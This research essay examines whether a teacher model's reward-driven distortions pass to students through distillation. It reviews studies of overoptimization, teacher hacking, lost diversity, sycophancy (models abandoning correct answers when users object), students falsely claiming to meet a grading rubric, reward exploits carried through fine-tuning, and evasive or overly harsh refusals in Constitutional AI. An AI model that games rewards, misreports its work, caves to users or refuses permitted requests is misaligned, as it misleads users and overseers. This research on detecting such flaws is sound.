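In one experiment, a student with 7 billion parameters started at 56.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher from 28.5% to 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation, which imitates the teacher as a whole, lowered the student's score to about 50%, while training on the checkpoint ratio raised it to 63.1%. This is good evidence that a teacher's reward-driven shift can be separated from its general ability. But the reward checked for correct answers, so the shift here was mostly a gain in capability, and the experiment provides little evidence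 about flaws copied from a human-preference proxy.

The choice of checkpoint matters. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) developed a general form of on-policy distillation around a teacher and a reference model, and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives why imitation can always be written this way:

KL( p ‖ q ) = KL( p ‖ p_ref ) − E_p[ log( q / p_ref ) ]

Here p_ref can be any model that gives every answer some probability, so imitating the teacher is equivalent to KL-penalized training on the "reward" log(q/p_ref), even if nobody trained the teacher on a reward. If p_ref is the student's base model, this implicit reward includes every difference between the teacher and that model, including format and knowledge. *D^2-OPD* (2026) instead measures how far post-training moved the teacher from its own reference model.

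Even with the right pair of checkpoints, the scale of the ratio is unknown because β cannot be determined from them. A difference of 16 nats could come from a modest reward gain under a weak penalty or a large gain under a strong one. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that no single value of α suited every teacher and student, and they adjusted α during training.

The ratio is also unreliable for text that neither checkpoint would write. If one checkpoint gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a hundred million, the ratio is 4.6 nats, but the difference may be noise because both networks have hardly seen such text. Long answers seem to have this problem. After 40 training steps, students trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens had moved further toward the teacher by this measure than students trained on up to 2,000, but scored 45.6% on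 AIME problems against 48.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the ratio became unreliable late in the answers. *REOPD* (2026) warns that multiplying the ratio by a constant above 1, to push a student beyond its teacher, can amplify extreme values.

The ratio has the same problems when used to measure inheritance. The summed ratio was clearly negative on long answers from a Qwen model that had not yet trained on the teacher's signal, so zero is not a natural baseline. Researchers would do better to compare two students on the same prompts, use short answers, and check whether a few extreme tokens account for the result.

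### Four test cases

The cases below test what the definition should count.

| Source of the training answers | Reward gain | Proxy–gold gap | Checkpoint ratio | Inherited pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, filtered by a reward model | Positive | Usually positive | Undefined | Yes |
| Teacher trained on a perfect reward | Positive | Zero | Positive | Yes, but with no proxy error |
| Prompted teacher without reward training | Often positive | Either sign | Zero | No |
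| Teacher trained for an unrelated task | May have no meaning | May have no meaning | Depends on spillover | Only through spillover |

Filtering human answers by a reward shifts their distribution toward higher reward, so the definition should treat the writers and the filter together as the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding every answer that fails a test is the smallest change, in KL divergence, that makes all the answers pass. If one answer in 20 passes, for example, the filter moves the distribution log 20 ≈ 3 nats from what the writers produced.

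With a perfect reward, the proxy and gold rewards are the same, so the teacher cannot overoptimize. The student still inherits the teacher's optimization, which its recorded KL omits, so the proxy–gold gap cannot be the only measure. Checking final answers in mathematics comes close to a perfect reward, though it can pass a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number.

A base model prompted to give careful, polite answers may score well on a reward model, and a student trained on those answers may end up many nats from the student's own base model. Neither the score nor the distance comes from inherited reward pressure, because no reward influenced the answers. If the developer tried 100 prompts and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, then reward did influence the answers. As with best-of-n, this selection adds at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats compared with picking a prompt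 at random. The choice of InstructGPT's SFT checkpoint by reward-model score was a similar kind of selection.

In the last case, a teacher is trained to pass programming tests and then writes recipes for a student. The tests give every recipe the same reward, so an ideal tilt would leave the recipes unchanged. But a real network may generalize, for instance by writing everything as numbered steps. This spillover belongs in the definition because it comes from the teacher's reward training. Researchers can't detect it from the reward, but they can from the checkpoint ratio if they measure it on the student's prompts.

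### An experiment that would isolate the inherited share

The most direct test would train three otherwise identical students from one base model on the same prompts, one with a teacher's answers from before RLHF, one with the same teacher's answers from after RLHF, and one with human-written answers. The two versions of the teacher share a base model, its knowledge and most of its format, so a difference between their students should come from the RLHF stage.

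The human-written control shows how far ordinary fine-tuning moves this base model, and so how much of a distilled student's total KL would occur without a model as teacher. It cannot isolate the effect of reward training, because people differ from the teacher in many other ways.

The result could be stated as a transferred share:

( average reward of post-RLHF student − average reward of pre-RLHF student ) / ( average reward of post-RLHF teacher − average reward of pre-RLHF teacher )

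where the reward is the one used in the teacher's RLHF. If RLHF raised the teacher's score by 2 standard deviations and the students differ by 1.2, the transferred share is 60%. Gold scores for all the models would show how much of the transfer is real improvement. With scores about as spread out as the base model's, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two students takes roughly 1,600 answers from each. The researchers would also need several training runs per student, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

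Filtering and low-temperature sampling both change the tilt, so the data should be unfiltered samples at temperature 1. If the reward favoured length, cutting the answers to equal length would remove part of the effect, so the researchers should report results with and without length matching. The RLHF teacher has also had extra training, which could affect its student regardless of the reward. To control for this, the researchers could train another student from a teacher given the same number of training steps with randomly assigned rewards. Training students on answers from several checkpoints along the RLHF run would show whether their scores rise steadily with the teacher's.

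Shenfeld and colleagues came close to comparing students taught before and after a teacher's reward training. They fine-tuned a model on an RL-trained model's outputs, but they were studying forgetting and did not report a matching student of the same teacher from before its reward training. Chen and colleagues compared answers from a large chat model with a student's own answers, but the two models differed in knowledge and style as well as reward training.

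## How much is inherited: controlled experiments and open model families

The best evidence on inherited proxy pressure comes from experiments designed for other purposes. One group continued reward training from an already overoptimized model, another measured how a student copies its teacher's mistakes, and others followed open model families from one training stage to the next. Each experiment lacks something needed to measure inheritance, usually a reward-trained teacher or a matching control.

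### Starting from an overoptimized policy

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether further training on a better reward can repair a model that an earlier proxy has damaged. In iterated RLHF, a developer repeatedly collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model on them and optimizes the policy again.

Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which they first fine-tuned on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labelers and supplied the gold reward. In each of four rounds, it labeled preferences between pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller proxy reward model on those labels, usually with 70 million parameters, and then ran 6,000 steps of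 reinforcement learning against it. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

They started each round from the original SFT model, from the policy the previous round had produced, or from a policy made by averaging the weights of the previous round's first and last policies.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice, especially when each new reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. In the first round, gold reward turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold reward even beyond that distance. Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved in every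 round under the same scheme for sampling old comparisons, so the scheme does not explain why the continued policies failed.

The averaged starting points gave an intermediate result. Gold reward improved steadily from round to round but stayed below that of the SFT restarts, and averaging did not restore the runs that had overoptimized most. The averaged policies did substantially better with a 160-million-parameter proxy reward model, so the harm from a bad start depends partly on the quality of the later reward model.

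Each new proxy was trained on gold-labeled comparisons of the continued policy's own latest answers, so the labels should have penalized any flaw the policy was exploiting. The continued policies still failed to recover, which is good evidence that the effects of starting from an overoptimized policy can outlast accurate feedback.

The experiment is weaker evidence about distillation, because its policies inherited their predecessors' weights. Copying weights preserves all of a policy's behaviour, including on prompts that no dataset covers, while training a student on text copies only part of it. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy: after prolonged optimization the policy varies its answers too little, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. A faithful student of such a policy would vary its answers just as little, but a less faithful one would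 keep more variety and might recover more easily, as the averaged policies did in most runs, so the experiment is probably close to a worst case for a distilled student.

The reward training was also almost unrestrained. The KL penalty was 0.0001 per nat, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward, and a lead of 0.02 points predicts a labeler's preference just 50.5% of the time. Milder training might leave damage that is easier to repair. Continuing from an earlier policy isn't always harmful, either. Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries by repeatedly resetting the reference than by keeping it fixed. The harm probably comes from continuing from a policy that has already passed its peak in gold reward.

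These runs are also a real example of unrecorded KL. The penalty in each round applied only to divergence from that round's starting policy. The continued and averaged policies had accumulated divergence from the SFT model over earlier rounds, so in the plots they begin the fourth round at a high KL.

### Copying a teacher's errors

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied imitation itself. They used Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, as an oracle and defined its distribution over answers as correct. Smaller T5 models served as teacher and student. For summarization, the researchers first trained both on the oracle's answers to 25,000 prompts, then trained the student on 200,000 prompts to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. On held-out prompts, they measured the student's distance from the teacher, which the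 training was meant to reduce, and its distance from the oracle, which stood for true quality.

With one fixed answer per prompt and 50 passes through the data, a 250-million-parameter student kept moving closer to its 800-million-parameter teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the student also kept moving closer to the teacher on prompts it had never trained on.

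Generating new answers for every batch prevented teacher hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Stopping after one to three passes over the data also avoided it. Storing two or three answers per prompt reduced it. Using a half or a fifth as many prompts, with the total number of answers unchanged, made it worse. A developer who makes a few passes over a large and varied dataset should therefore see little teacher hacking.

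The teacher in this experiment had no reward training. It differed from the oracle because it had copied the oracle imperfectly, and nothing pushed its errors toward a reward. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate inherited proxy pressure, but it is relevant to whether fresh samples could reduce inheritance. Fresh samples worked here by making the student a more accurate copy of the teacher. If a teacher's distribution is tilted toward a proxy, a more accurate copy contains more of that tilt.

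The definition of teacher hacking also covers a student that starts closer to the oracle than its teacher is, and so moves away from the oracle by imitating the teacher well. Tiapkin and colleagues set this case aside as less realistic because teachers are usually larger and better than their students, but overoptimization could make it realistic. In the two-answer example, if the oracle gives A and B even odds and the student already matches it, perfect imitation of the 90/10 teacher would increase the student's divergence from the oracle from zero to 0.37 nats, and fresh samples would not prevent this.

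Tiapkin and colleagues also propose a warning sign that does not require an oracle. When the student trained on fresh samples, its distance to the teacher fell along a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. When it trained on fixed data, the distance departed from that line at about the point where teacher hacking began. A student that accurately copied the teacher's tilt would not trigger this warning, because it would be converging on the teacher as usual.

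Training the student on its own text does not always prevent the problem. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning, with the teacher's preferences as the reward. In one setting, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points and its behaviour closely matched the teacher's. In another, involving Qwen3-4B, the student also learned to tell which answers its teacher preferred, but its own answers collapsed onto a narrow set of pathological patterns. The student could exploit the teacher's preferences as a proxy, whether or not the teacher had been trained on a reward.

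### Imitations of ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that students trained this way improved in style, persona and instruction following but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers rating the answers had trouble seeing the difference between the imitations and ChatGPT, although other tests showed it clearly.

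If students of an RLHF model learn to please crowd workers without becoming equally accurate, the result resembles a proxy–gold gap. Crowd workers' ratings are close to what RLHF optimizes, and factual accuracy is part of what those ratings are meant to track. Such students may have copied the teacher behavior that its reward encouraged.

Imitation could produce the same result without any reward, since a student of limited capacity copies broad features such as tone and layout first. Training on answers by a fluent human writer might have produced a similar gap. OpenAI had not released a version of ChatGPT from before its RLHF, so there was no matching teacher to test this with. The study is still a useful warning about measurement, because the habits a researcher wants to detect may also inflate human ratings of a distilled student.

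### Lost variety in Olmo 3

Reward training tends to narrow a model's answers, so a loss of variety during imitation could be a sign of inheritance. Ai2 released checkpoints from every post-training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which lets outsiders see where variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used a sentence-embedding model to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

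The models form three branches. Think was trained on reasoning traces, Instruct was trained on a broader mixture of answers, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Branch | Source of SFT answers | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
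|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | Several, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think branch, almost all of the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers by other models. Ai2's own preference training and reinforcement learning left the total loss of diversity unchanged. Anyone who measured diversity only from the SFT checkpoint onward would conclude that post-training had not reduced it. The RL-Zero branch lost little diversity, even though Ai2 applied reinforcement learning to it directly.

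These figures are consistent with students inheriting the effects of a teacher's reward training through distillation, but they are also consistent with several other explanations. The most important is that R1's reward mostly checked correctness, so much of the resulting shift would be toward sound reasoning. Two teachers with similar training may also write alike. Karouzos and colleagues prefer this explanation, which would also apply to two human writers. The study has no comparison model trained on human-written answers.

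The comparison between Think and Instruct has a further problem, because Ai2 started the Instruct branch from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. The −38 is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The first removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second restored about 40% of the lost diversity. Nobody knows how much diversity the broader data alone would have removed from the base model.

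The recovery was also uneven. On WildBench, a collection of real requests to chatbots, the diversity score fell from 0.335 for the base model to 0.160 after the first round of fine-tuning and 0.129 after the second. On a Reddit summarization task, the second round raised the score from 0.168 to 0.268. Answers from OpenAI's chat models may have passed on a uniform conversational style while restoring variety elsewhere. This is only a hint, because a dataset with a uniform style from any other source could do the same.

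RL-Zero's high figure partly reflects how little those models learned. On the first attempt, they solved between 50% and 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for the final Think model. A judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. Diversity also depended on the type of reward. Training on instructions whose format a program can check retained 99% of the base model's diversity, while training on programming tests retained 88%. None of these runs used a reward learned from human preferences, so they don't show how much diversity RLHF would have removed.

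A model loses diversity whenever it stops making varied mistakes, so lost diversity alone doesn't show reward optimization. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, 83% of the diversity loss remained. The share was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and less than 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. Nearly all the apparent narrowing on HumanEval therefore came from the removal of wrong answers, an improvement the student's developer would want.

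Results from the Think branch also qualify the older finding that imitation does little for problem solving. After fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, the student solved 92% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, up from 56% for the base model. But with 16 attempts per problem, all the models solved between 94% and 97%, so distillation mainly made the student reliable at solving problems the base model could already solve.

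For creative writing, no automatic check can separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. Both finished branches lost about 63% of the base model's diversity in meaning on story prompts, but their wording became more varied, with the Think model's lexical diversity score rising from 0.23 to 0.80. One user described this pattern in the debate about text-davinci-002. GPT-4.1 mini still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, though a judge that sees only one pair at a time cannot penalize sameness across the whole set.

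Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning format caused the loss of diversity by making the Think models answer without a reasoning trace. They concluded that this did not restore diversity. Their figures support this for most tasks, which suggests that the fine-tuning had changed the model's answers and not just the format. Their conclusion leaves out an exception, summarization. On the Reddit task, removing the trace raised the final Think model's diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality fell sharply, however, so much of the restored diversity may have come from bad summaries.

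### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is more closely linked to human-preference rewards. Earlier work found that human raters and reward models sometimes favour a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. If reward training causes sycophancy, a student could learn it from a chat model's answers before receiving any reward training of its own.

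*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages (OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. Both Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 include separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The questions were multiple choice, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly from the model.

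How often a model changes its answer depends both on the force of the suggestion and on how strongly the model preferred its original answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

A model that gives its own answer 60% probability and the suggested one 20% has a log-probability gap of 1.1, while a model that gives them 98% and 1% has a gap of 4.6. A suggestion that reduces both gaps by 2 makes only the first model switch. Post-training increased a model's typical lead over its second choice by a factor of about 2 to 20. Finished models can therefore look less sycophantic than their base models while giving a user's claim just as much weight.

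Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The researchers added sentences such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and varied the speaker. Base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of being wrong. Across ten such comparisons, four datasets and five pairs of base and post-trained models, both models in a pair favored the same speaker in 196 of 200 cases, though some post-training recipes made the differences larger. A distilled student that defers to professors may therefore have learned this in pretraining, and a researcher who compared it only with its teacher could mistake the shared habit for inheritance.

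The tendency to give way in conversation arose differently. After the model had answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by the size of the gap, from least to most certain. On the MMLU test of general knowledge, the base models they could measure dropped at most 20% of their answers in every group, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more on its least certain questions. The finished models dropped more than half of their answers in the least certain group and between 6% and 52% in the most certain group.

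The Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint is the most informative about inheritance. It gave in more often than either later Tülu checkpoint in every group, so its rate was above 50% on its least certain answers. The rate for its base model, Llama 3.1, stayed at or below 20%. Ai2 had not yet applied any preference training to this checkpoint, but most of its training answers came from preference-trained models, including GPT-4o. The student thus acquired through imitation alone a behavior that researchers often attribute to preference training.

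A stronger version of the test separated the stages less clearly. When the user named a wrong alternative, finished and intermediate post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question. The OLMo-2 checkpoints, from SFT onward, switched on all of the answers they were most certain of, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints switched on between a third and three-quarters of theirs. But the Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half the time at every level of certainty, so this test gives little evidence that Tülu's switching came from its teachers.

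Even the result for the plain objection can be explained without a teacher's reward. Chat data often contain examples of users pointing out real mistakes and assistants accepting the corrections. A base model trained on these exchanges could learn to concede whenever someone objects, even if people had written every line. The chat template alone did not cause the behaviour, since the base models received the same template as their finished versions. But the study has no control trained on human-written conversations.

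Later preference training also had no consistent effect. DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give way, while OLMo-2 became more likely to do so at every stage. We therefore cannot safely assume that preference training made GPT-4o or any other teacher more compliant. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify which part of a training recipe caused the behavior.

Other studies that Yao and colleagues review disagree about when in training capitulation begins. One found that it grows mainly during preference training, and another found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon their answers about half the time under a simple challenge. Yao and colleagues tested only one follow-up message and measured only the first letter of the model's answer, so results could differ in longer conversations or for models that reason before answering. The OLMo-2 base model stopped answering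 with a letter after the follow-up, so there is no base figure to compare with the later models in that family.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare students distilled from the same teacher before and after the teacher's RLHF, although one may exist in a literature this large. The table shows which parts of such a comparison the main experiments include. The source is the teacher in every experiment except that of Wolf and colleagues, where it is the previous round's policy.

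| Study | Source trained on preferences | Passed on by imitation | Control without that training | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Yes, simulated | No, by weights | Yes | Proxy and gold reward |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | No | Yes | Not needed | Distance from an oracle |
| *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* | Yes | Yes | No | Ratings and task performance |
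| Karouzos and colleagues | In part | Yes | No | Diversity and quality |
| Yao and colleagues, on Tülu 3 | For most of the data | Yes | No | Changes of answer |

Only Wolf and colleagues combined a matching control with a measured reward, but their policies inherited weights. None of the experiments supports an estimate of how much of a teacher's reward gain reaches a student through the teacher's answers. The 62% loss of diversity in Olmo 3 can't serve as that estimate because it combines the effects of the teachers' rewards, the teachers' similarity to each other, and the removal of errors.

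Two further studies show that training answers can carry habits aimed at a reward. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a teacher was given a scoring rubric and told to maximize the score. Students fine-tuned on its answers and then trained by reinforcement learning often claimed to have met the rubric. When on-policy distillation replaced the fine-tuning, students showed only limited signs of this. The paper suggests that the teacher's answers already contained such claims, the students copied them, and reinforcement learning strengthened them whenever the judge mistook a claim for evidence. This explanation is plausible but untested. The teacher also got the rubric from its prompt, so the result doesn't show how much of a reward-seeking tendency learned in training would pass to students.

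*Countdown-Code* (2026) used number puzzles in which models train on a proxy reward while the researchers track the true reward separately. Fine-tuning a student on another model's answers could prime it to exploit the proxy in later reinforcement learning if those answers included exploits. Susceptibility varied with the model's size, architecture and pretraining data. The experiment clearly shows that a specific exploit can pass through supervised fine-tuning, but it does not measure how often an ordinary RLHF teacher's answers contain exploits, which a developer would need to know to estimate the effect in practice.

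Open model families now make the missing comparison practical. Ai2 has released Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after preference training, and each pair could serve as the two teachers in the experiment proposed earlier. The checkpoints from before preference training had already learned from other companies' reward-trained models, so even their students could inherit some reward optimization. The difference between the two students would therefore measure only the effect of Ai2's later training.

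## Training the student again on a reward that resembles the teacher's

A distilled student usually goes through its own reward training after distillation. This training worsens the inherited harm only if the new reward has some of the same errors as the teacher's. A high correlation between the two rewards does not prove that they share errors, because two good rewards also agree when both give good answers high scores.

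In the earlier example with normal rewards, the teacher's tilt was 4, the student's was 2, and the two rewards had a correlation of 0.5. The student's training raised the final model's average on the teacher's reward from 4 to 5. If each reward consists of equal parts true quality and an error of its own, and the two errors are independent, the correlation is exactly 0.5. The teacher's training then raises both quality and the teacher's error by 2.8 standard deviations. The student's training adds another 1.4 to quality and leaves the teacher's error unchanged, so the whole rise from 4 to 5 is improvement in quality. If instead neither reward tracks quality and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, every KL figure stays the same, but the whole rise comes from error.

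Reward models can share errors that come from the people who compare answers. In early work at Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more harmless of two answers, which probably favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) suspect in *Constitutional AI* that reward models trained on these comparisons learned to reward evasiveness. For new tests they told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but their standard RLHF models still used the old comparisons. Any later reward model trained on those comparisons would probably have the same error.

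Developers can also use one AI model to judge answers for several generations of students. Even rewards with no common source can have the same flaws. For example, two unconnected groups of raters may both mistake length for thoroughness, and Wolf and colleagues mention length bias as a commonly reported form of overoptimization.

### Zephyr: two OpenAI models, one recorded stage

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (*Zephyr*, 2023) started from the base model Mistral 7B and trained it entirely on other models' answers and judgments to produce the chat model Zephyr-7B. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about 200,000 of the 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, had generated for the UltraChat dataset.

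For preference training they used UltraFeedback, in which four models answer each of 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. They took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random choice from the other three as the rejected one. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 and the distilled model as the reference.

| Stage | Source of the data | Optimization that enters | Counted in KL from the reference |
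|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo's dialogues | OpenAI's RLHF of GPT-3.5-turbo | No |
| DPO | GPT-4's scores | GPT-4's preferences | Yes |

Tunstall and colleagues list both OpenAI models as trained with RLHF. OpenAI has not disclosed how much the raters or data behind the two models' rewards overlapped, so shared errors are plausible but unproven.

DPO's loss depends only on how far the student has moved from the reference, so it doesn't account for preferences the student already has. Suppose GPT-4 prefers answer A to answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the reference's odds of choosing A over B by e^10, or about 22,000. This factor is the same whether the reference had no preference or had already learned from GPT-3.5-turbo to choose A almost every time. Real training only approximates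 this solution, but it also tends to add the same preference twice.

After fine-tuning on all of UltraChat, the student showed an inherited habit of prefacing answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team filtered such answers out. It is unknown whether the habit came from OpenAI's RLHF or from its earlier fine-tuning.

Zephyr achieved much of its final score before DPO began. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, Zephyr won 85.7% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning and 86.1% after one epoch of DPO, a difference within sampling error. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, the same epoch raised the score from 6.64 to 7.00. The released model, trained with three epochs of DPO, reached 90.6% and 7.34.

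These figures do not show that the fine-tuning gain came from OpenAI's reward, because the team trained no control on human-written dialogues and much of the gain came from learning the chat format. When the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran DPO on the base model, the model struggled to learn the chat template and its win rate was 30.8%. A second round of fine-tuning on the answers GPT-4 had scored highest lowered the win rate to 78.5%, although the paper describes it as having no impact.

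GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also graded the benchmarks, so a flaw it favoured would have raised the student's scores. Training for three epochs of DPO gave better benchmark scores, even though the student had overfitted strongly after one epoch and went on to rank its training pairs perfectly. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours both models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. Zephyr's lead over other 7-billion-parameter models on four multiple-choice tests is better evidence of real quality, because those tests need no judge.

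### Constitutional AI: one reward continued, another reversed

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic ran both stages. The teacher was a "helpful-only" model, trained with RLHF on human comparisons of helpfulness alone, and it wrote all the supervised data. It answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticized and revised each answer four times, each time following a principle drawn at random from a written set of 16. It also wrote two answers to each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts, and these answers went into the training set unrevised.

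Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the resulting texts, about a million in total, 27% of which were unrevised answers. The abstract refers to fine-tuning "the original model", but the methods section specifies a pretrained one, so the student did not inherit the teacher's weights. They did all sampling at temperature 1, which preserves the teacher's bias toward high-reward answers without amplifying it.

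Reinforcement learning then started from the fine-tuned student. The reward model for this stage was trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI-generated comparisons of harmlessness. Human judgments of helpfulness therefore shaped both the teacher and the second reward, though the paper does not say whether the two sets of comparisons were the same. Any error in the crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness could reach the student twice, first through the teacher's answers and then through the new reward.

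Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned student more helpful than the pretrained model but less helpful than the models trained with RLHF. Partial inheritance would produce this ordering, but so would fine-tuning on helpful answers from any writer. The revised answers also scored lower on helpfulness than the originals.

For harmlessness, the second reward worked against the first. The helpful-only model became more harmful as its RLHF continued, probably because it grew more willing to assist with dangerous requests. Revision removed some of this harmfulness from the training answers, and reinforcement learning reduced it further, leaving the final model significantly more harmless than either the teacher or the fine-tuned student. A KL recorded for this last stage would therefore include both further optimization for helpfulness and the reversal of a side effect of the teacher's optimization.

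Bai and colleagues also trained ordinary RLHF models for comparison. These started directly from a pretrained model, so KL from the starting point would not be comparable between the two kinds of model.

With too much training, the constitutional models became overly harsh toward harmful prompts and added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Bai and colleagues saw better answers after they rewrote the principles and made the AI judge's labels less confident, which suggests that the second reward caused the problem. The paper does not test whether the bias inherited from the teacher made the problem appear sooner.

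### Qwen3: distillation in two phases

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a more recent pipeline for six smaller models, including Qwen3-4B. In the first phase, the student imitates answers from larger teachers, both with and without visible reasoning. In the second, called on-policy distillation, a teacher (Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B) scores the student's own answers. The teachers had gone through reinforcement learning.

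As shown in the discussion of checkpoint ratios, the second phase can be rewritten as training on a reward that comes entirely from the teacher. It still does not add the teacher's tilt to the student's, because the student stops moving when it matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher's tilt is 4 and imitation has given the student a tilt of 3. Ideal on-policy distillation takes the student to 4, which is 8 nats from the base model in the normal example. Training the student on the teacher's original reward, with the teacher's original penalty, would instead add 4 to its tilt, taking it to 7, or 24.5 nats from the base model.

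Compounding can begin when someone else uses the distilled model as a starting point, as researchers often do with Qwen3 models. Chains of teachers can also grow longer. *Learning beyond Teacher* distils Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 into Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for mathematics. Qwen had already used distillation to train both students and the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, although the later 2507 release may have been trained differently. By default, the method measures the teacher's shift from the student's starting model, which already contains part of what earlier teachers passed on.

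### Reference models in overoptimization research

Some studies of overoptimization have started from a policy that had already learned from a reward-trained teacher. Gao and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, but Wolf and colleagues used Pythia fine-tuned on the supervised split of AlpacaFarm. According to *AlpacaFarm* (2023), that split contains 10,000 examples from Stanford's Alpaca dataset, whose answers Stanford had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

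Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike, who said that the model "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable". The policy that Wolf and colleagues call their SFT model therefore learned from a teacher whose reward training had raised human ratings more than ability.

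Nobody has measured how much of that tilt a 410-million-parameter student picked up from 10,000 answers. Suppose it was 2 nats. First-round gold reward turned negative at about 200 recorded nats. The total at that point would be (√2 + √200)² ≈ 242 nats if the inherited and new tilts were aligned, as in the normal example, and 202 if they were unrelated. The 200-nat threshold is therefore a poor guide for a project that starts from human-written answers. The comparison between ways of starting each round is safer, because every policy in the experiment descends from the same SFT model.

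Aouad and colleagues use Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as their reference policy. It was released after the Qwen3-4B described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and may have been trained differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the two models separately, with very different results.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, win rate with an AI judge | 9.5 | 43.4 |
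| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 19.1 | 47.4 |
| GPQA, science questions | 41.7 | 62.0 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 81.2 | 83.4 |

The judged win rate more than quadrupled, which could reflect more optimization for preferences. But mathematics and science scores also improved a great deal, so the later model was more capable too. The scores alone are not enough to determine which teacher or reward produced the change.

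This hardly matters for Aouad and colleagues' main finding, because the line they fitted in √(log M) has a constant that absorbs any fixed advantage the reference already had. The KL axis needs more careful interpretation, because KL is measured from the 2507 model, which may not be the reward-blind policy in the theorem.

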